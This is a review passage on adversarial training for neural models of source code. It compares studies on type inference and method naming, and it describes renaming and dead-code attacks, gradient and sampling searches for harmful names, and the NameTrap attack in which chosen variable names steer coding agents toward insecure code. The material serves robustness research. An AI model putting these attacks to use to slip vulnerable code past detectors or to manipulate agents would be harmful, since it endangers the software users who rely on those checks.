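# Why adversarial training makes neural models of source code only modestly more robust

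## Neural models of source code and how adversarial training works

A neural model of code is a neural network that takes a program as input and predicts something about it, such as the type of a variable, a name for a function or whether the code has a security flaw. Software engineers use these models to complete code, search it and find bugs. The predictions often depend on details that do not affect the right answer. For example, a model may predict a variable's type correctly but get it wrong after a programmer renames the variable, even though the program behaves the same.

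Adversarial training is a method for making models less sensitive to such changes. During training, a search looks for the harmless change to each example program that damages the prediction most, and the model learns from the changed program. The method comes from image recognition. Its results on code are mixed. *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) reports small gains for models that infer types, while *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) reports much larger gains for models that name methods.

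### What the models predict

Languages such as JavaScript let a programmer write a function without declaring whether its arguments are numbers or strings. Type inference recovers that information from the rest of the code. In Bielik and Vechev's version of the task, each sample is a program and a single position in it, so 1,000 training programs yielded 139,915 samples. The model chooses among nine labels for the position: string, number, boolean, void, four kinds of function that differ in what they return, and a label for everything else. The TypeScript compiler supplied the correct labels.

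In method naming, which many papers call code summarization, the model receives the body of a method and predicts its name. *code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) treats a name as a short sequence of words, or sub-tokens, so the correct answer for `setMaxConnectionsPerServer` is "set max connections per server". The average name has about three sub-tokens. Programmers in open-source projects tend to choose short, precise names, so the task is a reasonable test of whether a model has recognized what a method does.

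Vulnerability detection is usually a yes-or-no question about whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. An error here does more harm than a clumsy method name, and someone who wants flawed code to pass inspection has a reason to look for a change that flips the answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers, gives the example of an automated build pipeline that lets dangerous code through because a small change made the model miss it.

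### How a program reaches the network

The simplest way to present code to a network is as a sequence of tokens. The statement `total = price * count` becomes `total`, `=`, `price`, `*`, `count`. Most models also split compound names, so that `ArrayList` becomes "array" and "list". In Alon and colleagues' experiments on method naming, this splitting raised a sequence model's score by about ten points.

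A compiler first turns the token sequence into an abstract syntax tree, in which the inner nodes stand for constructs such as loops and assignments and the leaves hold names and constants. In the example, the assignment node has two children, the leaf `total` and a multiplication node with the leaves `price` and `count`. A path-based model uses paths through this tree from one leaf to another, for instance from `total` up to the assignment and down through the multiplication to `price`. Alon and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two Java methods that both count how often a character occurs in a string, one with a do-while loop and the other with a for loop. Some of their tree paths differ in a single node, even though the token sequences look quite different.

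A graph keeps the tree and adds connections to it. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, link each token to the next one, each use of a variable to the places where the program may last have read or written it, and each assigned variable to the variables in the expression that produced its value. In the example, `total` gets edges to `price` and `count`. The graphs are large, with an average of 2,228 nodes and 8,350 edges in their C# data.

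### Four ways of processing it

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes a sequence one element at a time. At each step it combines the next token with its state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step, and learned gates set how much of the old state to keep. Information about a variable at the top of a file has to pass through every step in between to affect a prediction at the bottom. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second pass from the end to the beginning, so every position has context from both sides. Bielik and Vechev gave theirs the nodes of the syntax tree in order, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave theirs the sub-tokens of the program text. DeepTyper, a model for type inference, connects all the variables with the same name through an extra layer between two LSTM layers.

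A graph network attaches a vector of numbers to each node and updates it by passing messages along the edges. In the gated graph network, or GGNN, that Allamanis and colleagues applied to code, every node computes a message from its own vector, with a different learned function for each type of edge. Each node then adds up the messages that arrive and merges the sum with its old vector:

$$h'_v = \mathrm{GRU}\Big(\sum_{u \to v} f_k(h_u),\; h_v\Big)$$

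Here $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$, $f_k$ is the message function for edges of type $k$, and GRU is a gated unit similar to the one in an LSTM. They repeated the update eight times, so a node's vector can reflect information from up to eight edges away. A graph convolutional network, or GCN, is a simpler variant without the gated unit.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, an architecture in which each position can draw directly on every other position, however far apart they are in the file. The network computes a weight for each pair of positions and forms each position's new vector as the weighted sum of the others' vectors. CodeBERT, which was pre-trained on code and natural-language text, is a transformer, and so are the large language models now used for much of the work on code. Bielik and Vechev tested a version that runs on graphs, which they call GNT.

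The path-based model code2seq samples 200 leaf-to-leaf paths from a method's syntax tree. An LSTM encodes the nodes along each path as a vector, and the model combines this vector with the sub-tokens of the two leaves. A second LSTM then generates the method name one word at a time, reweighting the paths for each word. On the smallest of three Java datasets, Alon and colleagues reported a score of 43.0 for code2seq, compared with 35.2 for a bidirectional LSTM with more than three times as many parameters. *Assessing Project-Level Fine-Tuning of ML4SE Models* (2022) still describes code2seq as a popular and strong baseline.

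### Changes that leave the right answer alone

A semantics-preserving transformation changes a program's text but not its behaviour. A label-preserving modification may also change what the program does, as long as the correct answer to the task stays the same. Every semantics-preserving transformation is therefore label-preserving for tasks such as type inference, where the answer follows from the program's meaning, but the reverse does not hold. The table gives some small examples.

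| Change | Before | After | Behaviour | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `n = a.length` | `size = a.length` | same | same |
| Add dead code | `return x;` | `if (false) { int k = 0; } return x;` | same | same |
| Rewrite a condition | `x > 0` | `0 < x` | same | same |
| Replace a number | `wait(2)` | `wait(7)` | different | same |
| Replace a string | `send("get")` | `send("load")` | different | same |
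| Add a parameter | `def inc(x)` | `def inc(x, y)` | may differ | same |

Bielik and Vechev allow all of these kinds of change, because a type-inference model that correctly labels `2` as a number should do the same for `7`. Whether the wider set is valid depends on the task. If a program reserves ten places in memory and writes to place 9, replacing the 9 with 90 changes no types but creates a vulnerability, so the change would not be valid in a test of vulnerability detection. Most other studies keep to semantics-preserving transformations. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) lists the common ones as renaming, inserting statements that never run, replacing statements with equivalents, reordering unrelated statements, and deleting comments and other text that never executes. Its experiments used eleven transformations and checked that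 the altered code looked no less natural than the original. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used eight, including inserting print statements and wrapping the whole method body in a try/catch block.

A short function shows what renaming can do. Bielik and Vechev use this one, which turns the text of a colour code into a number and extracts its red component:

```
(hex, radix) => {
  v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
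  red = v >> 16;
}
```

The model can withhold a prediction where its confidence is low. On the original code, it correctly labels `v`, `parseInt` and the constants 1 and 16 as numbers and `substring` as a string, and makes no other predictions. When `hex` is renamed to `color` in both places, the model wrongly labels the parameter a number and `substring` a boolean, each with a confidence of 0.9. It still labels `parseInt` and `v` correctly, but its confidence drops from 1.0 to 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The text at `parseInt` itself is unchanged. An adversarial example is a program, like this one, that a label-preserving modification has altered so that the model's prediction becomes wrong.

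### Why code is harder to attack than images

Adversarial examples first drew attention in image recognition, where an attacker can slightly brighten some pixels and darken others. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) limits the change in each pixel to a small fixed amount that a person wouldn't notice. Because pixel values are continuous, the gradient of the model's loss (a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability) directly shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

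None of this carries over to code unchanged. Names are discrete, so there is no variable name one per cent of the way from `hex` to `color`, and a reader can see every edit. The changed program must also remain valid, so a new name can't collide with one already in use, and an inserted statement has to compile. Renaming a variable changes its declaration and all of its uses together, and in a network that processes the whole file, each of those positions can affect the prediction at every other.

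*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) traces the study of renaming attacks on neural models of code back to Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*. Their attack gets around the problem of discreteness. It represents a variable's name as a vector $v$ with one entry for each name in the model's vocabulary, 1 for the current name and 0 for all the others. With the weights of the model fixed, the attack computes the gradient of the loss $J$ with respect to this vector and takes a step uphill:

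$$v' = v + \eta\,\nabla_v J$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The result is no longer a single name, since many entries are now nonzero, but the largest entry marks the name that the gradient favours most as a replacement. The attack renames the variable accordingly, runs the model to see whether the answer has changed, and repeats the step if it has not. To force one particular wrong answer, it steps downhill on the loss for that answer instead.

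In one example from Yefet and colleagues, the model code2vec names a sorting method `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. After the attack renames `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicts `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. Adding an unused variable called `upperhexdigits` at the end of the same method changes the prediction to `escape`. Across the models they attacked, Yefet and colleagues could force a prediction of their choice up to 89% of the time and some wrong prediction up to 94% of the time. They point out that renaming cannot affect a model that replaces every variable name with the same placeholder. However, such a model loses the information in names like `hex`, which programmers usually choose for a reason.

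Renaming is still a problem for much newer systems. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for models that repair bugs, found that renaming only local variables caused a 50.5% to 57.31% drop in the rate at which at least one of ten proposed patches works. The effect varies more among large language models. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), which uses the CruxEval tests of whether a model can work out what a short program does, renaming lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average, but GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.24% to around 76.4%.

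### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss on the training programs small. Adversarial training looks for the weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \subseteq \Delta(x)} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this expression, $w$ stands for the weights, $x$ for a program and $y$ for the correct answer, with $x$ and $y$ drawn from the data $D$. $\Delta(x)$ is the set of modifications allowed for that program, $x+\delta$ is the program after some of those modifications, and $L$ is the loss. Mądry and colleagues gave the objective this form for images, and both of the 2020 studies adapted it to code. The maximization inside the brackets attacks the current model, and the minimization outside them trains the model against that attack. If the worst-case loss is small on a program,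 no allowed modification of that program can mislead the model. That guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, but for code the search is so hard that training has to use an approximation.

Each step of adversarial training starts with a small batch of programs and their correct answers. With the weights held fixed, the procedure generates a set of allowed variants of each program (20 in Bielik and Vechev's training), computes the loss on each variant, and keeps the one with the highest loss. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the kept variants, just as ordinary training does with the original programs. Because the weights have changed, a different variant may now have the highest loss, so the next step has to search again.

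Ramakrishnan and colleagues state the objective for a k-adversary, an attacker who may apply a sequence of k transformations, and train with k equal to 1. Transforming syntax trees during training is slow, so they transform the programs beforehand and leave a hole in most of them for a name or a string. During training, they fill the hole with a gradient step in the style of Yefet, Alon and Yahav.

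Data augmentation also trains on altered programs, but without the search. In the version that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used for comparison, the training data contain each original program and a copy with one random transformation, and the model minimises the sum of the two losses. Suppose a variable has ten possible names, nine of which give a loss of 0.1 and one a loss of 3. A random choice picks the bad name one time in ten, and the average loss over the ten names is only 0.39, so the average stays low even if the model never learns to handle the bad name. A search that tries all ten returns the bad name every time, until the weights have changed enough that another name is worse. The search requires more computation. Yefet and colleagues, whose version of adversarial training minimises the ordinary and adversarial losses together, found that it made training about three times slower.

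### How the studies score a model

Method naming uses the F1 score, which gives partial credit. Precision ($P$) is the share of predicted sub-tokens that occur in the true name, recall ($R$) is the share of the true name's sub-tokens that the model predicted, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. If the true name is `setMaxConnections` and the model predicts `setConnections`, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report F1 on the unmodified test programs and again after attacking each one.

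For type inference, Bielik and Vechev define robustness as the share of test samples for which no allowed modification produces a wrong answer. A refusal to answer does not count as wrong. One wrong answer among hundreds of variants is enough to fail a sample, and samples that the model gets wrong without any modification also count as failures. Bielik and Vechev can test only some of the modifications, so the reported figure is an upper limit that a longer search could lower.

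The attack success rate counts only the samples that the model answers correctly before the attack. It is the share of these for which the attack finds a modification that makes the answer wrong, so a lower rate is better. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022), which restricts its attack to new names that look natural in context, reports rates of 53.62%, 27.79% and 35.78% against CodeBERT on three tasks. The attack success rate and robustness can give rather different impressions of the same model. If a model answers 88 of 100 samples correctly and an attack breaks 44 of those, the attack success rate is 50% (44 of 88) and robustness is 44% (44 of 100).

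## The view that adversarial training alone is not enough

In 2020, Bielik and Vechev trained five neural networks to infer types in JavaScript and TypeScript, both normally and adversarially, and then attacked both versions of each. Adversarial training raised robustness by at most seven percentage points, and even the most robust network still failed on more than 40% of the test samples. They concluded that adversarial training should be combined with other measures, and proposed letting the model abstain when it is unsure and removing irrelevant parts of the program from its input. In an earlier version of their paper, they wrote that adversarial training used alone "improves the robustness only slightly or even not at all".

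They chose type inference partly because a programmer's tools would query such a model again after every edit. If the predicted types change whenever someone renames a variable, the model is of little use, however accurate it is on finished code.

### The design of the experiment

Bielik and Vechev took programs from popular projects on GitHub. They dropped files with fewer than 100 or more than 3,000 tokens. They also removed duplicates, including near-duplicates that shared more than 70% of their three-token sequences, which eliminated about a tenth of the files. They then split 3,000 programs equally into training, validation and test sets, keeping each project within a single set so that a network could not score well on the test by remembering other files from the same project. Intermediate expressions count as samples too, so `x + y` gives three samples, one each for `x`, `y` and the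 sum.

The two sequence models (LSTM and DeepTyper) and three graph networks (GCN, GGNN and GNT) are all small by current standards. In the earlier version of the paper, each token or node has a vector of 128 numbers. Training a basic LSTM takes about two minutes on one graphics card, according to Bielik and Vechev's code page.

Besides renaming identifiers and replacing constants, the search could make structural modifications, which change the shape of the syntax tree. One of these wraps an expression in a conditional with identical branches, so `v >> 16` might become `v >> ((3 < 8) ? 16 : 16)`. The result is the same, but the network has several more tokens to process.

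To build a variant of a program, the search draws a random probability and then changes each position in the program with that probability, picking the replacement at random from those allowed. Some variants therefore differ from the original in one or two places and others in dozens. The search skips positions that cannot influence the prediction, which are easy to identify in a graph, but it does not use gradients, as the renaming attack of Yefet, Alon and Yahav does. One round of renaming over the whole training set took 0.1 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for a round of structural changes.

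During training, the search tried 20 new modifications of each sample in every epoch (one pass through the training data). In the earlier version of the paper, when several of the 20 produced a wrong answer, the network learned from all of them, not only the one with the highest loss. Bielik and Vechev estimate that this made the training data up to 100 times larger. In testing, they tried 1,300 modifications per sample, made up of 1,000 renamings and 300 structural changes. These were the same kinds of modifications as in training, which favoured adversarial training.

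### What adversarial training gained and cost

Bielik and Vechev trained each network three times with different random seeds. The table shows the medians, with the gains in percentage points.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, ordinary training | Robustness, adversarial training | Gain in robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2% | 87.5% | 44.9% | 51.9% | 7.0 |
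| GGNN | 86.6% | 86.1% | 52.1% | 57.9% | 5.8 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4% | 87.1% | 52.4% | 55.1% | 2.7 |
| GNT | 89.3% | 88.3% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 |
| GCN | 82.6% | 81.9% | 49.1% | 49.3% | 0.2 |

Out of 1,000 test samples, the LSTM gets 519 right under every modification tried, up from 449. It gets about 125 wrong even without an attack. The other 356 it gets right when they are unmodified but wrong under at least one modification. The GGNN goes from 521 robust samples to 579, DeepTyper from 524 to 551, and the GNT from 474 to 500. The GCN gains two samples, which is well within the variation between its three runs.

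Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The trade-off is good for the LSTM, which is robust on 70 more samples and correct on 7 fewer. DeepTyper is robust on 27 more and correct on 13 fewer, and the GCN loses more correct answers than it gains robust ones.

These networks always give an answer, so their robustness cannot exceed their accuracy, and the gap between the two is the room for improvement. Per 1,000 samples, the attack could break 433 of the LSTM's correct answers before adversarial training and 356 afterwards. For the GGNN, the figures were 345 and 282. Even in these two most favourable cases, adversarial training reduced the number of breakable answers by less than a fifth. The measure is strict, but a user who wants the predicted types to stay correct through ordinary editing has reason to want a strict one.

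### Why the gains might be small

Bielik and Vechev's explanation starts with how much of the program a network reads. A few places in the code usually determine a variable's type. In `v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)`, knowing that `parseInt` returns a number is enough. But a network that processes the whole file computes its answer from all of it, which can be hundreds of lines, so a new name far from `v` can change the result. To become robust, the network has to learn to ignore every irrelevant position, whatever code appears there.

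The number of possible changes makes this hard to learn. A file with ten variables and 1,000 possible names for each has about $10^{30}$ combinations of names, even without any inserted code. Training covers only a tiny sample of them. Renaming a variable is also more disruptive than slightly changing a pixel's brightness, because it replaces one input vector with a quite different one everywhere the variable occurs.

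Finally, the code sometimes does not contain the answer. In a function such as `(a) => { log(a); }`, nothing shows whether `a` is a number or a string. A network may often predict the type correctly from a descriptive parameter name, but renaming the parameter removes the only evidence, and training on the renamed code cannot restore it. Because the network must always answer, it is likely to fail on many such samples however well the training works. This is the main argument for allowing it to abstain.

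Together these points make a coherent case, but the comparison in the table tests only the result they are meant to explain. It varies the training method and the architecture, but not how much of the program a given network can read, how many changes an attacker can choose from, how large each change is, or how many types the code leaves unspecified.

Comparing architectures comes closest to testing the idea that models lack robustness because they read the whole program. In the earlier version of the paper, an LSTM that read the syntax tree had a robustness of 4.18% after ordinary training, whereas a graph transformer reached 54.86%. Bielik and Vechev attributed the difference to the graph, in which each node receives information only from nodes within a limited number of steps. They also let each node learn when to stop updating, and half of the nodes stopped after fewer than three steps.

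The final results support this much less clearly. The LSTM in those results, listed on the code page as a version with attention, is only 2.5 points less robust than the GNT after ordinary training, and DeepTyper, which also reads the program as a sequence, is slightly ahead of all three graph networks. If reading the whole program stopped adversarial training from working, the LSTM should have gained the least from that training, but it gained the most. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since each network had just three runs. A direct test has to shrink the input and keep everything else the same, as Bielik and Vechev try to do with their own remedy.

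The claim that the allowed changes are unlimited holds for structural changes, since one can always insert another piece of dead code. It does not hold for renaming, because a network with a finite vocabulary can distinguish only finitely many names. Bielik and Vechev themselves note that one could try every renaming if a prediction depended on few enough positions. For a whole file, there are far too many combinations to search. The table does not show how much a longer search in training would have helped, because every adversarially trained network had the same 20 attempts per epoch.

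The experiment contains no image models, so it cannot show that a single change to code is more disruptive than a change to pixels. Individual cases make the idea plausible. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, show a 70-line Python file in which renaming the parameter `config` to `__tmp0` changes the predicted type from the correct `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model invented. But one edit was often not enough to make the prediction wrong, so their procedure kept adding edits until it was, and some of the resulting programs looked very different from the originals.

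One benchmark helps distinguish types that the code doesn't determine from types that a model fails to work out. In *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 188 functions from the standard library of Haskell, a strictly typed language, and supplied the types of everything each function calls, so the compiler can derive exactly one correct answer. They replaced all meaningful names, including type names, with labels such as `f1` and `T1`, and checked that the rewritten code still compiled. The best of 64 large language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the right type for 55.85% of the functions.

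Missing information cannot account for those errors, because the code determined every answer. The figure does not apply directly to JavaScript, and newer models outperform the ones tested. Still, it suggests that abstaining when the code doesn't determine the type would solve only part of the problem. He and colleagues also found signs that models fine-tuned on code rely too much on names, while models fine-tuned on mathematics are more likely to work out the type by reasoning. A model's training data may therefore matter as much as how much of the program it reads.

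### Would more data or a larger model change the result?

More training data alone made Bielik and Vechev's graph transformer more accurate but no more robust. A thousand training programs is very little, and a network with more examples might learn which parts of a program matter and so become robust, so the earlier version of their paper tested training on 10,000. Accuracy after ordinary training rose from 89.33% to 93.36%, while robustness went from 54.86% to 54.37%.

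More data helped adversarial training somewhat. Adversarial training lowered the graph transformer's robustness by about half a point on the small training set, but raised it from 54.37% to 56.92% on the large one. The gain is small, but it gives the objection some force, and a further tenfold increase in data might have added more. Bielik and Vechev released the larger dataset with their code, so others could repeat the comparison with the final versions of the networks.

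The objection that the experiment used small networks still stands, and no published study seems to have repeated it with a large language model. Later work shows that larger models still have the weakness the experiment was meant to fix. Lucchetti and Guha studied the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of StarCoderBase, a model pre-trained on a large body of source code. They collected thousands of Python and TypeScript prompts for which the model predicted the right type until they renamed variables or types or deleted other type annotations. Because they kept only the cases in which these edits caused an error, their data do not show how often the model fails.

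Lucchetti and Guha's main result led them to a different explanation for the errors. They infer that the model can still work out the type, but that the edited prompt no longer triggers it to do so, probably because the edited code looks unlike its training data. For each prompt, they recorded the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) before and after the harmful edits, and averaged the difference over many prompts. Adding this average to the activations on new programs corrected many of the errors. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it restored the right answer in 90% of the Python cases and 75% of the TypeScript cases in which renamed types had caused the mistake.

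If that is right, reading the whole program is less of an obstacle than Bielik and Vechev suppose, at least in a large pre-trained model. The model would still contain the knowledge needed for the right answer after the edit, and adversarial training might only have to teach it to use that knowledge. Nobody has tested this, since Lucchetti and Guha did not use adversarial training.

The most recent evidence concerns coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run tools. *NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack that uses variable names to steer agents towards writing insecure code. Across six agents, deliberately chosen names succeeded 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. Aider was the most affected relative to random renaming, at 56.0% against 20.0%. Names therefore still influence much newer systems, and average performance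 under random renaming still understates what an attacker can do.

The computation required may explain why nobody has tried the original experiment on models as large as StarCoder and CodeLlama. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) calls adversarial training impractical for such models because it takes a great deal of computation and requires full access to the model's parameters. The paper proposes a method that needs no training, so its case is stronger if adversarial training is impractical. Both models' parameters are public, and researchers do fine-tune models of this kind, so the main obstacle is the computation needed to search repeatedly for harmful variants.

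Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned six language models without the search. They trained each model separately on 33 datasets, 32 of which contained task descriptions altered with typing errors, synonyms or rephrased sentences, and tested the resulting 198 models on writing Python programs. Compared with fine-tuning on unaltered data, the loss of performance under such alterations usually shrank by around 4% to 6%, and the share of tasks solved at the first attempt usually fell by around 1% to 3%. This resembles the modest gains and small losses that Bielik and Vechev found. It is at most a parallel, though, because the alterations affect the English description rather than the code, and training on them is data augmentation rather than adversarial training.

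### Results on other tasks

Type inference may be an especially hard case, because one file contains many samples and a single renaming can affect them all. Bielik and Vechev also allow a wider set of changes than most studies do. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues report much larger gains for method naming, so the type-inference result can't be assumed to hold for every model of code.

Later work on other tasks is also more favourable. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes two methods that improved both accuracy and robustness, whereas all five networks in the type-inference experiment lost accuracy. One method, SPACE, defends against renaming by changing the continuous vectors that represent the code inside the network. It can then use gradients to find a harmful change directly, which largely avoids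 the difficulty of searching among discrete names. Bielik and Vechev had considered this kind of training and thought its main limitation was that it cannot represent structural changes. A changed vector also may not correspond to any program a person could write.

Another survey, *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), summarises a comparison of five forms of adversarial training on two tasks, code summarization and identifying a program's author. Robustness depended heavily on the variants used in training, and variants that misled the model helped much more than programs that had merely been altered. This fits the idea that the gains in type inference were small partly because a random search missed many of the harmful variants. If so, the small gains are less of a reason to doubt adversarial training itself.

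A recent positive result comes from code search, where a model ranks pieces of code by how well they match a plain-language question. The attack in *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) modifies a piece of code so that it appears more relevant to a question than it is. After fine-tuning on such examples, the model resisted two attacks on unseen test data, and the modified code scored as less similar to the question than before. However, both attacks were fixed in advance, one against the model before fine-tuning and the other against a different model. Bielik and Vechev used a harder test, searching for new harmful variants against each network after its training was complete. The code-search model might do considerably worse on that test.

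## The view that adversarial training works well when the training attack is strong

Ramakrishnan and colleagues (released in 2020, final version 2022) found much larger gains. They trained two kinds of model to name methods and attacked both with semantics-preserving transformations. Adversarial training raised the F1 score under attack by about 14 points (74%) for a bidirectional LSTM and by about 6 points (27%) for code2seq.

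One possible reason is that training used the model's gradients to search for harmful names, whereas Bielik and Vechev drew names at random. Several later studies support the view that a stronger training attack brings larger gains, although some of these gains look smaller when converted to robustness.

### Eight transformations and a hole to fill

Three of the eight transformations rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. Three others add a branch that never runs, a print statement, or a try/catch block around the whole method body. Of the remaining two, one replaces `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison, and the other unrolls a while loop by one step.

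Most of these leave something open, such as the new name or the text to print. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a program that they have transformed in advance, with a hole where the open choice belongs, a program sketch. For a method that finds the largest number in an array, the sketch for renaming the local variable `best` might look like this:

```
int HOLE = values[0];
for (int v : values) {
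  if (v > HOLE) HOLE = v;
}
return HOLE;
```

Training can reuse the sketches in every epoch. With eight transformations and 150,000 training programs, there are at most 1.2 million sketches. An attacker who applies five transformations in a row can choose among $8^5 = 32{,}768$ sequences, so covering them all would require almost five billion sketches. Training therefore uses a single transformation per program.

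### Choosing the token with one gradient step

The model's vocabulary may contain thousands of tokens that could fill the hole, and running the model on each would be far too slow. The gradient step of Yefet and colleagues needs only one forward and one backward pass to choose a token, however large the vocabulary is.

The choice can still be wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and replacing one token with another is a large change. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also prove that finding the worst attack exactly is computationally hard, so some approximation is unavoidable.

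Training then picks whichever of the eight transformations gives the highest loss over a whole batch of programs, rather than picking one for each program. Suppose renaming a parameter raises the loss most on average across a batch, but one method in the batch is more sensitive to an added print statement. The model still trains on the version of that method with the renamed parameter. The training attack is therefore weaker than the objective requires, even though its choice of names is better informed than a random draw.

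### What the method-naming experiment found

The experiment used two Java and two Python datasets, each with 150,000 training programs. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared ordinary training, data augmentation and two forms of adversarial training. One form filled the holes with random tokens, and the other used tokens chosen by the gradient step.

Adversarial training and augmentation expose the model to the same kinds of transformed program, so comparing them directly tests whether searching for damaging transformations helps. In the published version of their paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that adversarial training beat augmentation in every evaluation they performed, so exposure to transformed programs alone did not produce the full gain.

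The reported gains also allow a rough estimate of the scores. The LSTM's gain of 14 points, or 74%, implies that adversarial training raised its F1 under attack from about 19 to 33. For code2seq, the rise was from about 22 to 28. The LSTM would thus have started slightly behind code2seq and finished ahead of it, which fits the published finding that code2seq is harder to make robust. Ramakrishnan and colleagues offer only a conjecture about the reason. Both models still do poorly under attack, so the case for adversarial training here rests on the size of the improvement, not the final scores.

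On csn/java, one of the Java datasets, models adversarially trained against one transformation at a time also did better than ordinarily trained ones against sequences of five. They had never seen such combinations in training, so they must have learned something more general than how to handle individual altered programs. However, the sequences were drawn from the same eight transformations used in training, so this result doesn't show how the models would handle unfamiliar ones.

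In the published version, Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tested the models on code from other sources. The robust models did better on this unseen code, which suggests that training had made them less dependent on the naming habits of particular projects. They were not clearly better when moved from one programming language to another.

A stronger attack could lower all of these scores. *Security of Language Models for Code* describes a 2021 attack by Srikant and colleagues that also predicts where in a program a change will do the most harm. On the same task, it succeeded 1.5 times as often as Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack. Srikant and colleagues also showed that adversarial training could use their attack, so a better attack can improve the defence as well as expose its limits.

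### Retraining on sampled renamings

In *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for harmful names using only the model's output probabilities, without a gradient. Their models classify C and C++ programs by which of 104 programming problems they solve. The programs come from an online judge, a website that automatically checks submitted solutions. After filtering, the dataset had 38,924 training programs and 9,718 test programs.

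The search is a form of Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution. At each step, it picks a random variable or function in the program and proposes a random new name that the program does not already define. It then computes the ratio

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - p(y \mid x')}{1 - p(y \mid x)}$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer $y$ for the current program $x$, and $x'$ is the program after the renaming. If the ratio is at least 1, the search keeps the new name. Otherwise, it keeps the name with probability $\alpha$. For example, if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and a renaming lowers this to 0.6, the ratio is 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the search always accepts. If the renaming instead raises the probability to 0.95, the ratio is 0.5 and the search accepts half the time. Accepting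 some unhelpful names keeps the search from getting stuck when no single renaming makes the situation worse for the model.

This renaming search produces only valid code. Zhang and colleagues compared it with GeneticAttack, a method designed for ordinary language that replaces words with similar ones. GeneticAttack misled the LSTM on 92.5% of the samples, but only 11.1% of the misleading programs were valid. The renaming search misled it on 71.3% of the samples.

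For adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues generated 2,000 adversarial examples from the training set, added them to that set, and trained new models from scratch. They did this for a bidirectional LSTM and for ASTNN, a network that takes syntax trees as input and was the most accurate model on this benchmark. They then ran the attack again on the new models. The last column of the table is the product of a model's accuracy and the share of attacks that failed, which approximates its robustness against this attack.

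| Model | Training | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Approximate robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | ordinary | 92.9% | 71.3% | 27% |
| LSTM | adversarial | 94.0% | 46.4% | 50% |
| ASTNN | ordinary | 98.2% | 92.1% | 8% |
| ASTNN | adversarial | 98.1% | 54.7% | 44% |

These gains, of about 24 and 37 percentage points, are several times larger than any in the type-inference experiment. Retraining also made the LSTM more accurate and lowered ASTNN's accuracy by only a tenth of a point. *Security of Language Models for Code* mistakenly gives the rates after retraining, 46.4% and 54.7%, as the success rates of the attack itself.

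The method is simpler than the full training objective, which requires a new search for adversarial examples after every change to the weights. Zhang and colleagues searched once, against the ordinarily trained model, and the adversarial examples made up only about 5% of the new training set. They also tried other amounts, from 1,000 to 3,000 examples. More examples tended to make the models more robust, but beyond a certain point accuracy began to fall.

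The task probably explains part of the success. One program in the data contained a variable called `sushu`, the Chinese word for "prime number" in Latin letters, and renaming it to `maxindex` changed the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that names like this are useful clues in the training data, but adversarial examples break the link between name and answer, which pushes the model towards other evidence. In this task, unlike in type inference, other evidence is always available, because what a program does determines which problem it solves. The attack also used only renaming, a narrower set of changes than Bielik and Vechev allowed.

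### Searching among vectors instead of names

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, introduced SPACE, the defence mentioned earlier that changes the vectors inside the network instead of the names in the code. Its training objective looks for the worst shift of the sub-tokens' vectors, called embeddings:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon} L(w,\, E(x)+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

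$E(x)$ is the table of vectors for program $x$, and $\delta$ is the shift. The total size of the shift may not exceed $\epsilon$, as measured by the Frobenius norm $\|\delta\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of $\delta$'s squared entries.

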